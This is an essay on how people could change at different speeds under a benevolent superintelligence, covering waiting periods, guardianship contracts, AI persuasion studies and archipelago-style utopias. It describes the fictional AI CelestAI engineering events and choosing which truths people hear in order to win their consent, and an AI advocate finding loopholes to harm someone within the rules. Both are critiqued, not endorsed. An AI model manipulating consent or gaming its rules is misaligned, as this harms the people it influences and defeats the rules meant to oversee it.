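Yudkowsky's remedy was to make dangerous changes difficult. People who wanted to rewire their own brains would first have to learn the neuroscience, and for the most dangerous changes they would have to discover it themselves. He suggested that a superintelligence might be justified in banning standard textbooks in some fields. People would still be free to harm themselves by their own efforts, but he hoped that by the time they were able to, they would be smart enough not to. He distinguished powers that people grow into from powers that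 a superintelligence gives them too early.

Several commenters found this unconvincing. One noted that people without textbooks cannot learn from others' mistakes and must repeat them. Another doubted that being able to recreate a power was much evidence that someone would use it well. These objections to withholding textbooks seem right. Requiring years of study would still do some good, because a moment of weakness rarely lasts that long, but a waiting period could provide the same delay without keeping anyone ignorant.

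Yudkowsky also defended the more general idea that a benevolent superintelligence might not offer certain choices at all. He had once told people that it would surely respect their decisions, but later came to think he had believed this partly because it was easy to defend. He compared the wish for control to that of an acquaintance who drove across the country because he was afraid of flying, although flying is safer. He also argued that people do not consider gravity tyrannical, even though it holds them to the ground without their consent.

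Withholding an offer is milder than banning something, as long as people have another way to get it. For example, someone who wants to leave the Earth can build a spaceship. But if a superintelligence does nearly all the world's science, most people could never alter their brains without its help, and its refusal would amount to a ban. A short list of refusals, such as never helping anyone arrange their own endless torture, would be fairly easy to justify. The case gets weaker as the list grows to include choices that are merely unusual, such as giving up all one's friends.

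### Waiting periods and trial runs

A simple waiting period would require a person to ask for a dangerous change and then ask again 30 days later. If her lapses are independent, meaning that a lapse today doesn't change the chance of one next month, she has a 1 in 100 million chance of lapsing on both of two given days. The waiting period then raises her chance of lasting a century from 2.6% to 99.96%.

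But lapses caused by grief, depression or infatuation often last for months, and someone who asks for a change during one will probably ask again. The table shows how the protection weakens as more lapses outlast the wait, with the daily probability that a lapse begins still at 1 in 10,000.

| Share of lapses that last more than 30 days | Chance of holding out for a century |
|---|---|
| None | 99.96% |
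| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 2.6% |

A longer wait would catch more of these lapses, but it would also delay people who have good reasons to change. The 81-year-old widow would have roughly a 0.4% chance of dying during a 30-day wait for the cure for ageing. It would make sense to base the wait on how reversible the change is, with little or no delay for a cure she could stop and a long one for an alteration she could never reverse. Even then, no waiting period can separate long lapses from sincere changes of mind. A widower who asks every month for five years to forget his wife may really want to.

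Another commenter suggested trial runs, like those Windows XP used for new screen resolutions. The computer went back to the old setting after a few seconds unless the user confirmed the new one, in case they could no longer see the screen. A memory upgrade could similarly switch itself off after a month unless the lawyer asked to keep it.

Asking a person to confirm a change after trying it works for changes to her abilities but can fail for changes to what she wants. Someone who has altered herself to care only about pleasure will confirm the alteration, because it is a great success by her new standards. The superintelligence could instead restore her old mind before asking her to decide. Even that might not be enough, because if she remembers the bliss she may crave it as an addict would, and if she forgets it she has learned nothing from the trial. Yudkowsky worried most about people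 who would ignore a warning because they meant only to try a change for a while.

### Appointing a guardian

A commenter accused Yudkowsky of forgetting another safeguard in Wright's novel, the "Werewolf Contract", in which a person appoints someone who may use force to keep him away from addictions and harmful mental alterations. Nobody can foresee every state of mind they might fall into over a thousand years, so a guardian who can judge each situation as it arises has an advantage over a fixed list of prohibitions. Another commenter added that signing the contract in one sensible moment could protect a person through all the weak moments that followed.

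Yudkowsky asked what gives a person's past self the right to coerce his future self, and whether a Christian could sign a contract letting the Church convert him back if he ever lost his faith. If the law refused to enforce that contract, it would already be relying on some view of which states of mind are bad, and one could ask why it didn't simply prohibit them. The commenter who had raised the contracts replied that people's rationality varies, so at some point in the coming centuries a person will almost certainly be less rational than he is today, and his earlier self will then be the better judge.

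Both points are sound, but they apply to different cases. The reply justifies a guardian who steps in during an evening of despair, while Yudkowsky's question counts against one who holds a man for life to the opinions he had when he was young. In Wright's novel, Orpheus, the richest man in history, shows where the second could lead. He has altered his mind so that his values can never change, and another commenter remarked that he is as out of touch in Phaethon's time as a crusader would be in modern Rome.

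If Phaethon could cancel the contract instantly, he could do so in the moment of weakness it was meant to cover, but if he could never cancel it, he might end up like Orpheus. A notice period of, say, a year avoids both problems, because the contract would outlast most lapses but still let him leave after a lasting change in his values. The contract could also expire every ten years unless he renewed it.

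A contract only helps people who sign it. Phaethon refuses out of pride, and Yudkowsky thought that many people would do the same and that ruin was a cruel punishment for it. A default could help here too. A superintelligence could place every adult under a mild form of guardianship from the start and let anyone leave after a year's notice. Proud people could still refuse, but they would have to do so calmly and well in advance.

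### Small steps that each seem welcome

A person can end up somewhere she would have refused to go without ever having a weak moment, and none of these safeguards would stop that. Stiegler (1990), in *The Gentle Seduction*, a story first published in 1989, follows an ordinary woman through a series of changes to a life she would have turned down at the start. A pill that mends a bad back is easy to accept, and a pill that puts a computer in her head comes later. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in a note also titled *The Gentle Seduction*, lists headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and immortality among the steps. The woman worries about each one until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter".

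Ending up with a life that one's earlier self would have refused does not by itself show that anything went wrong. A six-year-old would refuse most of what fills an adult's week, and nobody thinks growing up harms her. But an opt-in rule that applies to each step separately does not measure how much a person has changed overall. Suppose each step preserves 95% of what she cared about just before it. After twenty steps, only about 36% (0.95²⁰) of her original concerns remain. A superintelligence could catch this by comparing her with the person she was ten years earlier. It could also tell her, before the first step, where people who take it usually end up.

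*The Gentle Romance*, Ngo's 2025 story inspired by Stiegler's, includes a similar warning. A lonely man wears smart glasses for several months before he turns on their AI assistant. It tells him early on that he will one day live in virtual worlds and no longer identify with his body, and he argues with it. Later he considers a brain implant for weeks, and its safeguards make him check every edit two or three times. Eventually he and his wife leave their bodies, merge their minds and join a larger group mind, while billions of other people choose to keep their bodies or remain individuals.

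He has a warning, time to think and repeated checks, yet readers disagreed about the result. Some found it hopeful, and others thought that the couple had slowly died without noticing. The man's reliance on an AI model of his future self supports the second view. He comes to depend on its advice long before the implant, so his earlier changes influence the later ones. Someone in his position might benefit from keeping at least one adviser who had not changed with him.

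### When an AI arranges the yes

*Friendship is Optimal*, an entry in the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes on an online story by Iceman, describes a games company that builds an AI called CelestAI to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". The company promises that this will be completely consensual. CelestAI needs a person's agreement before it can upload them into its virtual world, but it keeps asking however often they refuse, and it accepts a yes given in anger. It also knows enough psychology to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, as it does with a character named Lars. It tells the company's employees only what it believes to be true, but it chooses which truths they hear and when.

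Stiegler's heroine and the people CelestAI uploads all consent, and in both stories people may end up where their earlier selves would not have gone, but the offers come about differently. A woman with a bad back has a reason to want the pill before anyone offers it, and the pill would be the same if she were likely to refuse. CelestAI chooses the facts, the moment and even the surrounding events because they will get people to agree. One test of any offer is whether whoever makes it would have presented it differently if that had been more likely to win agreement. Stiegler's story does not entirely pass this test either, since the makers of the pills presumably wanted people to take them.

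Two readers who discussed Lars disagreed over whether it would be enough to limit the AI's methods. One would have let the AI give Lars new facts, point out conflicts among his wishes and offer moral arguments, but not exploit a quirk of his brain, for example by humming a tune that erased a preference. The other replied that everyone's values contain inconsistencies, and that a clever enough speaker could use them to lead a person to any position using only permitted arguments. He compared this to a word ladder, a puzzle in which the player changes one letter at a time, turning COLD into WARM through CORD, CARD and WARD.

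The second reader is probably right that no list of forbidden methods would be complete. But this does not support his further claim that there is no reason to prefer one method to another if the result is the same. The ladder leads to WARM only because somebody chose WARM as the goal. A superintelligence that used the same permitted arguments without aiming for a particular answer would have no reason to pick the sequence that led to WARM.

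### How far AI systems already shift people's views

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, then compared their views with a control group's. Models that combined the most persuasive techniques moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points if they had initially disagreed. Training a model for persuasion and telling it to supply many facts increased its persuasiveness much more than tailoring its arguments to the individual. The most persuasive models also made more false claims.

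Effects were smaller on a subject people had firmer opinions about. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

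Knowing about the listener may make an AI more persuasive in a debate. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short online debates with either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponents, such as their age and politics, it was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without that information, it was about as persuasive as humans.

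People would presumably be more cautious about changing their brains than their opinions about a tax, so these numbers may overstate how easily an AI could get someone to consent to an upgrade. They also understate it in other ways, because each participant had only one short conversation, with a model much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, whereas a superintelligence could talk to someone for years. A benevolent superintelligence would not lie, but it could still influence people by choosing which true facts to tell them.

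Shifts of this size matter most to undecided people. If the lawyer's colleague rates her wish for the memory upgrade at 45 out of 100, a push of 16 points would lead her to accept it, but if she rates it at 10, she would still refuse.

### Whether a neutral offer is possible

Suppose that a superintelligence can predict how this colleague will respond to every way of presenting the upgrade. She will accept if it first describes the pleasure of recalling every book she has read, and decline if it first describes what it is like never to forget an insult. It has to start with something, so in choosing how to start, it knowingly chooses her answer. A human doctor has the same kind of influence but cannot predict its effects as precisely. Saying nothing would also affect the outcome, because she would then go without an upgrade that she might have accepted.

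The superintelligence could give up some of this control. It could use a standard public description for everyone, or let her choose beforehand who explains the upgrade and who argues against it. It could also put the points in random order, which would remove any bias. But if half of the possible orders led her to say yes, the decision would depend on chance and would hardly be her own.

A superintelligence might do better to count a person's yes only if she would give it under every fair presentation of the offer. For someone with settled views, predicting her answer does no harm, because every fair presentation leads to the same one. If her answer depends on the wording, she has not yet settled on one, so the opt-in rule leaves her as she is and she can come back to the question later. This resembles Yudkowsky's advice to wait where people's wishes have a wide spread.

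Somebody would still have to decide which presentations are fair. If the list of fair presentations included every true and clever argument, hardly any answer would stay the same under all of them, as the word ladder illustrates. People could agree on a shorter list in advance, as one of their shared background rules, and each person could add to it for her own decisions.

Leaving undecided people as they are does little harm when the choice is about a memory upgrade, but the widow could die if she could not make up her mind about the cure for ageing. She might reasonably want the opposite default for that one decision, so that she receives the cure unless she firmly decides against it. An opt-in rule could allow this if she asked for it in advance.

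## Archipelagos: communities living at different speeds

A woman who wants to live without cars can refuse to own one, but she will still hear traffic from her bedroom. She wants a town without cars, which she can have only if her neighbours give theirs up too. Letting each person opt in separately doesn't help her, because her own choice can't quiet the street. A minority language needs speakers and an old school needs pupils, so people who want to keep either of them also have to choose their pace as a group.

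The members of such a group may live far apart. Suppose 2% of families want to keep the old schooling. In a town with 600 children, that is 12 pupils of all ages, too few for a school. Fifty such towns have 600 of these pupils between them, and if their families founded a town together, they could fill its classrooms without persuading anyone else to slow down. An archipelago of self-governing communities under a limited common authority would let people sort themselves this way, though they would have to leave the towns they live in now.

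Surroundings affect even choices that look private. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, recalled dieting while his colleagues left open boxes of free donuts in the doctors' lounge. He was free to walk past them, but he knew he would take at least one. Likewise, more people may smoke where there are cigarette billboards, even though a billboard doesn't injure or rob anyone.

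Nobody can protect the surroundings they need if the law ignores indirect effects like these. But treating them as legal harms gives everyone a reason to control everyone else. Opponents of the memory upgrade could push to ban it on the grounds that it destroys trust between colleagues, while supporters could push to make it compulsory because forgetful surgeons, they argue, endanger patients. Alexander proposed giving each side a place where its own rule holds.

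### Nozick's framework for utopia

Forty years earlier, the philosopher Robert Nozick had reached a similar arrangement through a thought experiment in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). You imagine a world and everybody in it. Each inhabitant may stay or leave for a world they imagine themselves, whose inhabitants may leave in turn. Nozick called a world that everyone is free to leave an "association" and a world that stops anyone from leaving an "east-berlin". He then asked which associations would last.

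An association is stable only if no group of its members would all be better off on their own, since such a group would secede. (Economists call the set of arrangements that pass this test the core.) You therefore can't rule as an exploitative king, because your subjects would prefer an identical world without you. Associations would also compete for members. If a doctor's presence is worth 100 to each of several associations and one offers her 60, another will offer 70, and the bidding will continue until she gets close to 100. By the same reasoning, people should sort themselves into communities by speed. If a third of a slow village would be happier with the memory upgrade in a village of their own, they will leave and found one.

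*Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009), a post on the blog A Thousand Nations, notes that Nozick's model assumes people can leave a world or create one without giving anything up. Real people lose things when they leave, so a community can mistreat its members and still keep them until staying is roughly as bad as leaving. If losing her friends, house and trade would be as bad for a villager as losing five good years, the village can make her life worse by almost that much before she leaves.

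Nozick also saw that someone could imagine inhabitants who wanted nothing more than to be their creator's slaves, and who would therefore never leave. He closed this loophole by forbidding people to imagine inhabitants in ways that the people imagining them know will make the inhabitants want to stay. The rule was a technicality in 1974, but it would matter a great deal in a world where communities could alter their members' minds.

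For the real world, he proposed a minimal state within which people could set up whatever communities they like. He doubted that any one society could suit everybody, and asked readers to imagine one that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball player Yogi Berra. Even if one existed, he thought, nobody could design it in advance, any more than cavemen could have planned the best society for all time. He preferred a "filter", in which people try out many communities and abandon the ones they dislike. This suits slow adopters, and he expected many people to wait and see how a community was working out before joining it. People can also return to a way of life they once rejected, as long as somebody remembers it.

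The state in this design is libertarian, but the communities need not be. They may restrict books or share all income equally, and they may refuse to let a member opt out while staying. Nozick thought a nation had no right to do that, because its citizens need never meet the nonconformists who annoy them, while people in a small face-to-face community can't avoid what their neighbours do. So a village could forbid its residents the memory upgrade, but a country could not. He was less sure about a village whose members do not jointly own the land. A majority there might want to ban visibly altered bodies from the high street, and he admitted that he did not know how to resolve such questions.

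A village can also change speed after people have settled in it. Nozick conceded that "don't join" is a better answer to a newcomer than "leave" is to someone with roots and friends in the place. He proposed that people could join under a contract that entitled them to compensation if the community later departed from its agreed structure, and could use the money to move. Under such a contract, a slow village that voted to admit the memory upgrade would have to pay its dissenters. They might be able to buy a house elsewhere with the money, but they would still have lost the slow village they joined.

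Nozick's framework weakens some of the safeguards that an opt-in rule might include. He would not let anyone impose waiting periods or compulsory information on new communities, even to correct for bad decisions. A woman whose village makes her wait 30 days before an irreversible change to her mind could, in a moment of despair, move the same day to a community with no waiting period. Delaying her departure would mean holding her in the village against her will. It seems better to let her leave at once and require every community to observe a waiting period for changes that would remove her wish or ability to leave again. This exception fits the spirit of the framework, which depends on people being able to leave a life they dislike.

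### Alexander's archipelago and its government

In Alexander's version, a wizard offers a free ship and a map of an undiscovered archipelago to any group large enough to start a colony. Colonies usually have a charter and admit only people who agree with it. Conservative Christians start one, free-market enthusiasts start another, and people who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge. The wizard then sets up a common government, UniGov, and gives it more tasks as problems appear.

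UniGov prevents war through a single military, to which every community contributes. It also deals with externalities. If some communities emit enough carbon to threaten the others, UniGov makes them stop, by force if necessary. Unwanted media also count as a kind of pollution. Each community decides how much contact it has with the outside, and nobody may bring televisions into a community that has chosen to do without them.

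Alexander thought UniGov's most important task was to protect people born into a community they never chose. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket from a UniGov embassy, and UniGov destroys any community that tries to stop them. Whatever else children learn, a UniGov representative teaches them all a class about the other communities and how to ask to leave. The list of places they could go always starts with the capital, a neutral city that admits everyone, and ends with the offer of a ship for anyone who can gather enough people to found a new community.

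The remaining task is to deal with people who take a community's benefits and leave before paying for them. In Alexander's example, parents move to a place with excellent schools and high taxes, then go home once their children have grown up. He suggested charging them extra tax afterwards. Differences in speed would create new cases. A man might spend a month in a fast community, take the cure for ageing, and return to a slow village where everyone else dies at 85. The village could turn him away, because communities in the archipelago may restrict immigration. But the same rule could prevent a woman who leaves a slow village at 20 to try a faster life from ever coming home, and the right to leave is less useful to cautious people if they may not be able to return.

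Alexander's list of tasks bears on Nozick's claim that the framework is equivalent to a minimal state, which the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a libertarian blogger's discussion of Kukathas, gives the state two jobs: stopping communities from attacking each other and protecting each person's right to leave. The archipelago is some evidence for Kukathas. Limits on carbon fit easily into a state that stops people harming each other, but compulsory lessons for every child go further. Without those lessons, the right to leave would mean little to someone who had never heard of anywhere else.

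Alexander thought the archipelago was impractical because the world has no empty frontier and people seldom use the exit rights they have. Americans can move to Canada, or among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons, because property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. A superintelligence could probably provide land, a house and an income almost anywhere, but it could not make someone's family want to move with them.

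A LessWrong member went further in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a criticism of the essay on Alexander's blog. The critic argued that a story that needs a magician has no implications for the real world, and that Alexander never explained who would run the government, control its military or write the curriculum. The critic also objected that people would pay taxes to a government in which they had no say. Commenters replied that the archipelago is a model for judging whether a step, such as a state's secession, goes in a good direction, and that every model leaves things out. A benevolent superintelligence could do the magician's work, which makes the complaint about magic much weaker. The question about the curriculum remains. A class that describes every community fairly is as hard to write as a neutral offer of the memory upgrade, and whoever writes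 it will influence where millions of children end up.

The same critic predicted that if anyone may leave over any quarrel, people will keep splitting off until each island holds only one or two people. But islands that have to support themselves need many workers, and people will put up with oppression in a community that produces the goods they want. A superintelligence that supplied food, medicine and housing everywhere would free people from oppressive islands, but it would also remove a practical reason to tolerate one's neighbours, so communities might become very small.

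### A separate utopia for each person

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) took this to its limit by suggesting a personal utopia for every human being. Each person would have an AI "advocate" that works from their extrapolated volition, and people could pool their resources to live together. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, forbidding unwanted torture and the use of a utopia as a weapon, and requiring any newly created mind to consent enthusiastically to its own creation. Nobody would have to speed up or slow down for anyone else. The widow and the man next door could both have the lives they want, but they would be neighbours only if both chose to be.

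In the comments, Thomas Cederborg described how someone could suffer even if everybody obeyed all these rules. Bob wishes nobody harm, but he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate therefore looks for a permitted way to hurt Steve. It creates OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in certain other circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He suffers horribly because of his own character, so nobody is torturing him. Steve, who regards OldSteve as a version of himself, would be horrified.

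A new rule could forbid this trick, but Cederborg thought that an AI far cleverer than the people who wrote the rules would find another. He compared the problem to keeping a clever AI in a human-designed box, when it is safer not to build an AI that wants to get out.

Roko answered that the AIs checking for aggression need not be weaker than the advocates, and that separation would leave them little to do. Most conflicts arise between people who live close together, and hardly anyone pursues a vendetta across an ocean. Roko also suggested a "cosmic block" that would keep Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg replied that Bob remembers Steve, so the block would require erasing Steve, and every conversation about him, from Bob's memory. An AI would then have to work out what Bob really wants from an incomplete memory.

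Roko also proposed letting anyone halt an activity they cannot bear in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as the activity uses. The system would destroy both amounts. Since both sides would lose resources, they would have good reason to negotiate. Cederborg pointed out that a majority with modest tastes could abuse this rule. Among 100 people with one unit each, 55 could give up 45 units to destroy everything the other 45 own, and still have 10 units to live on. Roko replied that the rules should prevent empty threats, but the majority in this example isn't making threats. It wants to harm the minority and would lose nothing it cares about by doing so.

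Roko admitted to having no fully satisfactory answer, and Cederborg seems right that fixed rules are not enough. But the danger comes from giving Bob an advocate that adopts all of his aims, including the punishment of heretics. A single benevolent superintelligence could build Bob everything else he wants and decline that part, so Steve would not have to rely on a perfect list of forbidden tricks. Cederborg suggested giving each person influence over which wishes about them any powerful AI adopts. Roko expected this to cause more conflict than dividing up territory, and it would need limits. For example, the lawyer who wants the memory upgrade hopes to beat her colleague to a promotion. If the colleague could strike out that wish, the colleague would again have a veto over anyone who changes faster than she does.

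### Speeds arranged by distance

In *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo arranges ways of life in shells around the Earth, with the most familiar at the centre and the strangest in distant galaxies.

| Level | What exists there |
|---|---|
| 0 | Present-day life without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty |
| 1 | The same life with more rational people and better institutions |
| 2 | Lifespans of centuries, with no unprecedented mental abilities |
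| 3 | Material abundance |
| 4 | Biological bodies that people can redesign as they like |
| 5 | Mechanical bodies as well as biological ones |
| 6 | Simulated worlds whose inhabitants still have a recognisably human psychology |
| 7 | Non-human minds that pursue things people value, such as discovery or freedom |
| 8 | Beings in the best possible states of welfare, perhaps vast numbers of small, euphoric minds |
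| 9 | Matter in whatever form best realises idealised values, perhaps with nobody there to experience it |

A calculation in a footnote shows why people with very different aims might agree to this. In it, people who love ordinary life value everything near the Earth at 100 points and everything far away at 1, while people with cosmic ambitions do the reverse. If they split both regions equally, each side gets 50.5 points. If the first group takes everything near the Earth and the second takes everything far away, each gets 100.

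Nardo has reasons to divide space rather than time besides avoiding a forced handover after a million years. People who love ordinary life often want their distant descendants to have it too, and want the places they hold sacred to last. People also have long experience with borders in space and very little with borders in time.

The design suits communities in separate galaxies better than neighbours on the same street. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, so a rejuvenated person with 1,400 years to live could cross only a small part of the Milky Way. People alive today would have to live their fast and slow lives fairly close together. The cure for ageing belongs to level 2, and a commenter asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave the Earth. Nardo thought this a plausible bargain, unless people with traditional lives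 did not mind such neighbours. Under that bargain, the widow would have to emigrate at 81 because the man next door minded her taking the cure. Nardo also imagined everyone keeping one traditional self on Earth and having millions of copies in space. That would comfort the widow only if she regarded the copies as herself, because the one who stayed on Earth would still die.

Firewalls would protect people like the woman learning the violin by keeping information from the stranger levels out of the inner ones. Nardo reasons that people who want an ordinary life do not want to live inside a science-fiction story, and might struggle to care about everyday concerns if they knew what others were doing with whole galaxies. Outsiders could also change these people's values by offering trades, presenting arguments or just revealing that they exist.

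However, the firewall conflicts with the right to leave. A woman growing old on level 0 cannot ask for a cure she has never heard of, or move to a level she does not know about. The founders' grandchildren never chose this ignorance, even if the founders did. Nardo acknowledges the injustice and proposes moving people to a higher level when they die, provided that they would endorse the move on reflection. Anyone who thinks death should be final would stay dead. The proposal would make the loss temporary for most people, but they would still spend decades growing frail, and their children would mourn parents who were alive somewhere else. It also replaces opt-in with extrapolated volition, because asking people while they were alive would breach the firewall.

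One reader objected that some ideals cannot coexist. If one person sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and another sees life under AI management as torture, dividing the universe between them will satisfy neither. Nardo replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about the whole universe, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about the Earth. But Nardo had no such answer for rival claims to a single site, such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Nozick had also accepted that his framework would not satisfy "imperialistic" utopians, his term for people who would force everyone into one pattern. This group includes someone who would force a neighbor to take a cure for aging, believing that nobody anywhere should die of old age.

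Nardo estimates a 5% chance of a stratified utopia by multiplying four guesses: a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that ordinary and exotic values have comparable influence, 45% that the two still want different resources when the division happens, and 30% that the division lasts. If it were certain to last, the product would be about 17%. Multiplying the guesses is crude, because the four conditions may not be independent. But it is sensible to doubt that the division would last, because people on Earth would depend indefinitely on the restraint of neighbours with nearly all the resources in the universe.

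### Borders that are too open or too closed

The four designs give people quite different ways to change speed.

| Design | Who chooses | What separates people | Common authority | How a person changes speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Any group that can attract members | Each community's own terms of entry | A minimal state | Leaves, then joins or founds another community |
| Alexander | A group with a charter | Distance, entry rules and limits on outside media | UniGov | Gets a free ticket from an embassy |
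| Roko | One person, through an AI advocate | Separate utopias, perhaps unknown to each other | Baseline rules and AIs that check for aggression | Changes their own utopia |
| *Stratified Utopia* | Whole groups of values, through trade, bargaining or another process | Distance and firewalls | Whatever upholds the division | Moves outward at death, or through a copy |

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) sorts the dangers of archipelagos by how well each community preserves its way of life and how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Ramsahoye hopes for strong communities with fairly open borders, so that people can move and learn from each other while the communities stay distinct. If borders are open but communities are weak, one expansionist culture may absorb all the others. Strong communities with closed borders trap their members, whether life there is good or bad.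 Weak communities with closed borders lose their culture, and nobody outside can help them recover it.

Ramsahoye imagines states that design their members' minds so that none of them ever wants to leave, which would make Nozick's loophole real. A right to leave would not help these people, so the common authority would also have to protect their ability to want something else.

In the same work, Aggarwal argues that protecting communities from takeover conflicts with protecting their members from imprisonment. A community that closes its borders and filters its news is safer from invading ideas, but it also traps its members, silences dissent and stops everyone from learning from other places. Opening up has the reverse effects. A good compromise is possible only if communities can keep out some influences without keeping out all of them, and Aggarwal leaves open whether they can.

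Alexander's archipelago offers one way to do this. A slow village can shut out advertisements for the memory upgrade, but every resident can visit an embassy and learns as a child that other places exist. Information then works much like opt-in, reaching the people who ask for it. Nardo's firewall blocks the answers along with the advertisements. It protects ordinary life more completely, but it decides for the residents what they may know. If a benevolent superintelligence staffed the embassy and answered questions without trying to recruit anyone, the embassy would be the better arrangement for most people. It would help the violinist less, because she would still know that a shortcut was available nearby.

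Even with fair information, everyone might end up living at the same speed. Ramsahoye counts this as a loss even if the shared culture is good, because other valuable ways of life would disappear. Nozick would have accepted it, because under his framework a single pattern can prevail only if everyone voluntarily chooses it. They disagree about whether a variety of communities is worth having when nobody wants to live in most of them.

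Ramsahoye argues that if ideas become easier to spread than to resist, the wider world may have to exclude expansionist cultures, or even eliminate them, to preserve variety. But a culture can also spread because it is pleasant to live in, and an authority that suppressed it for spreading would keep people in slower communities than they want. It would be safer to regulate how communities recruit. For example, the common authority could ban messages tailored to exploit a person's weaknesses and leave people free to join any community after a fair look at it.

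### A town that refuses the building

American towns already vote on how much of the AI industry to admit. In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that the industry won only one. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) attributes the results to worries about electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure.

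In June, residents of Monterey Park, California, voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centers citywide, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The ban will stand unless voters reverse it at a later election. Its supporters wanted to protect the city's air, drinking water and public health, and to prevent higher electricity and water rates.

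The ban gives residents control over land use and pollution within the city, but much less over electricity prices, because a data centre in the next town can draw on the same regional grid. It has almost no effect on how quickly AI enters their lives. A resident can still get advice from an AI model that runs in another state, and her employer can still use one to do part of her job.

Many of these voters may not have been trying to live more slowly. Mahoney's (2026) account of the November results, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses anger over utility costs and pollution, which someone who uses AI every day could easily share. If every town refused, the whole country would slow down, including people who wanted more AI. As long as only a few dozen refuse, companies can build elsewhere. A Monterey Park resident who wants to avoid AI will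 have no data centre in her city, but she will still have to compete for work with people who use AI.

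## Losses in rank for those who adopt slowly

A slow adopter can fall behind even if nothing in her own life gets worse. Suppose the lawyer who declines the memory upgrade ranks third among the ten lawyers at her firm. If all the others except the weakest accept it, she drops to ninth, though she remembers as much as before.

She may lose three things. The first is her rank, if she liked being among the best lawyers in the building. The second is something scarce, such as the single partnership the firm will offer this year. The third is some self-respect, because the memory she was proud of now seems poor. She could miss out on the partnership without caring about her rank, or fall to ninth in a year when the firm has no partnership to offer.

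In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick described how a person can lose standing in his own eyes. A man in an isolated mountain village can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours can sink only one. Everyone there thinks he is very good until the professional star Jerry West comes along. The man still shoots as well as before, but he can no longer think of himself as a good player.

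### Goods that abundance cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a drop in quality. Some, such as paintings by the old masters, can no longer be produced. Others, such as status symbols and quiet beaches, get worse as more people have or use them. Hirsch called these goods positional because access to them depends on a person's position in some other ranking, usually of wealth or qualifications.

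In *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its worth to its holder depends on how much of it others have. The lawyer's memory is positional in this sense, while the partnership is positional in Hirsch's sense. Having a better memory than her colleagues is worth more to her when partnerships are scarce.

Hirsch thought economic growth would make people compete harder for goods in fixed supply. Once people have enough food and clothing, they start to want leadership jobs and houses in the best suburbs, which growth cannot supply to everyone. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that made ordinary goods almost free would leave people with little to compete for except these. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch never showed why this competition is a problem to solve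 rather than a fact of life to accept. That seems right about holiday homes in the Hamptons, which most people manage without, but it offers less comfort to someone who had a good position and lost it because her colleagues changed faster than she did.

### A formula for absolute and relative income

Economists have studied these losses mostly through income, which is easier to measure than memory. Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, set out a common model, which in simplified form is

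W = ln(*y*) + *b* × ln(*y* / *a*)

where *W* is a person's wellbeing, *y* is her income, *a* is the average income of the people she compares herself with, and *b* is the weight she gives to the comparison. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each doubling of income worth the same amount. If *b* is zero, other people's incomes make no difference to her.

Suppose a slow adopter and everyone around her earn $40,000. A superintelligence then transforms the economy, and her income doubles to $80,000 while the average rises tenfold to $400,000. Her first term rises by ln 2, or 0.69. Her income is now a fifth of the average, so with *b* at 0.5 her second term falls by 0.5 × ln 5, or 0.80. Overall she is 0.11 worse off, the same loss she would have suffered from a pay cut of about 7% if nobody else's income had changed.

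The result reverses when *b* falls below ln 2 ÷ ln 5 (about 0.43). The table also shows the income that would leave her as well off as before.

| Weight *b* | Change in her wellbeing | Income that would leave her no worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.69 | $40,000 |
| 0.25 | +0.29 | $63,400 |
| 0.43 | 0 | $80,000 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | $86,200 |
| 1 | −0.92 | $126,500 |

Someone whose income kept up with the average would gain 2.30 whatever the value of *b*, because her relative income would not change.

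### What people choose and how they feel

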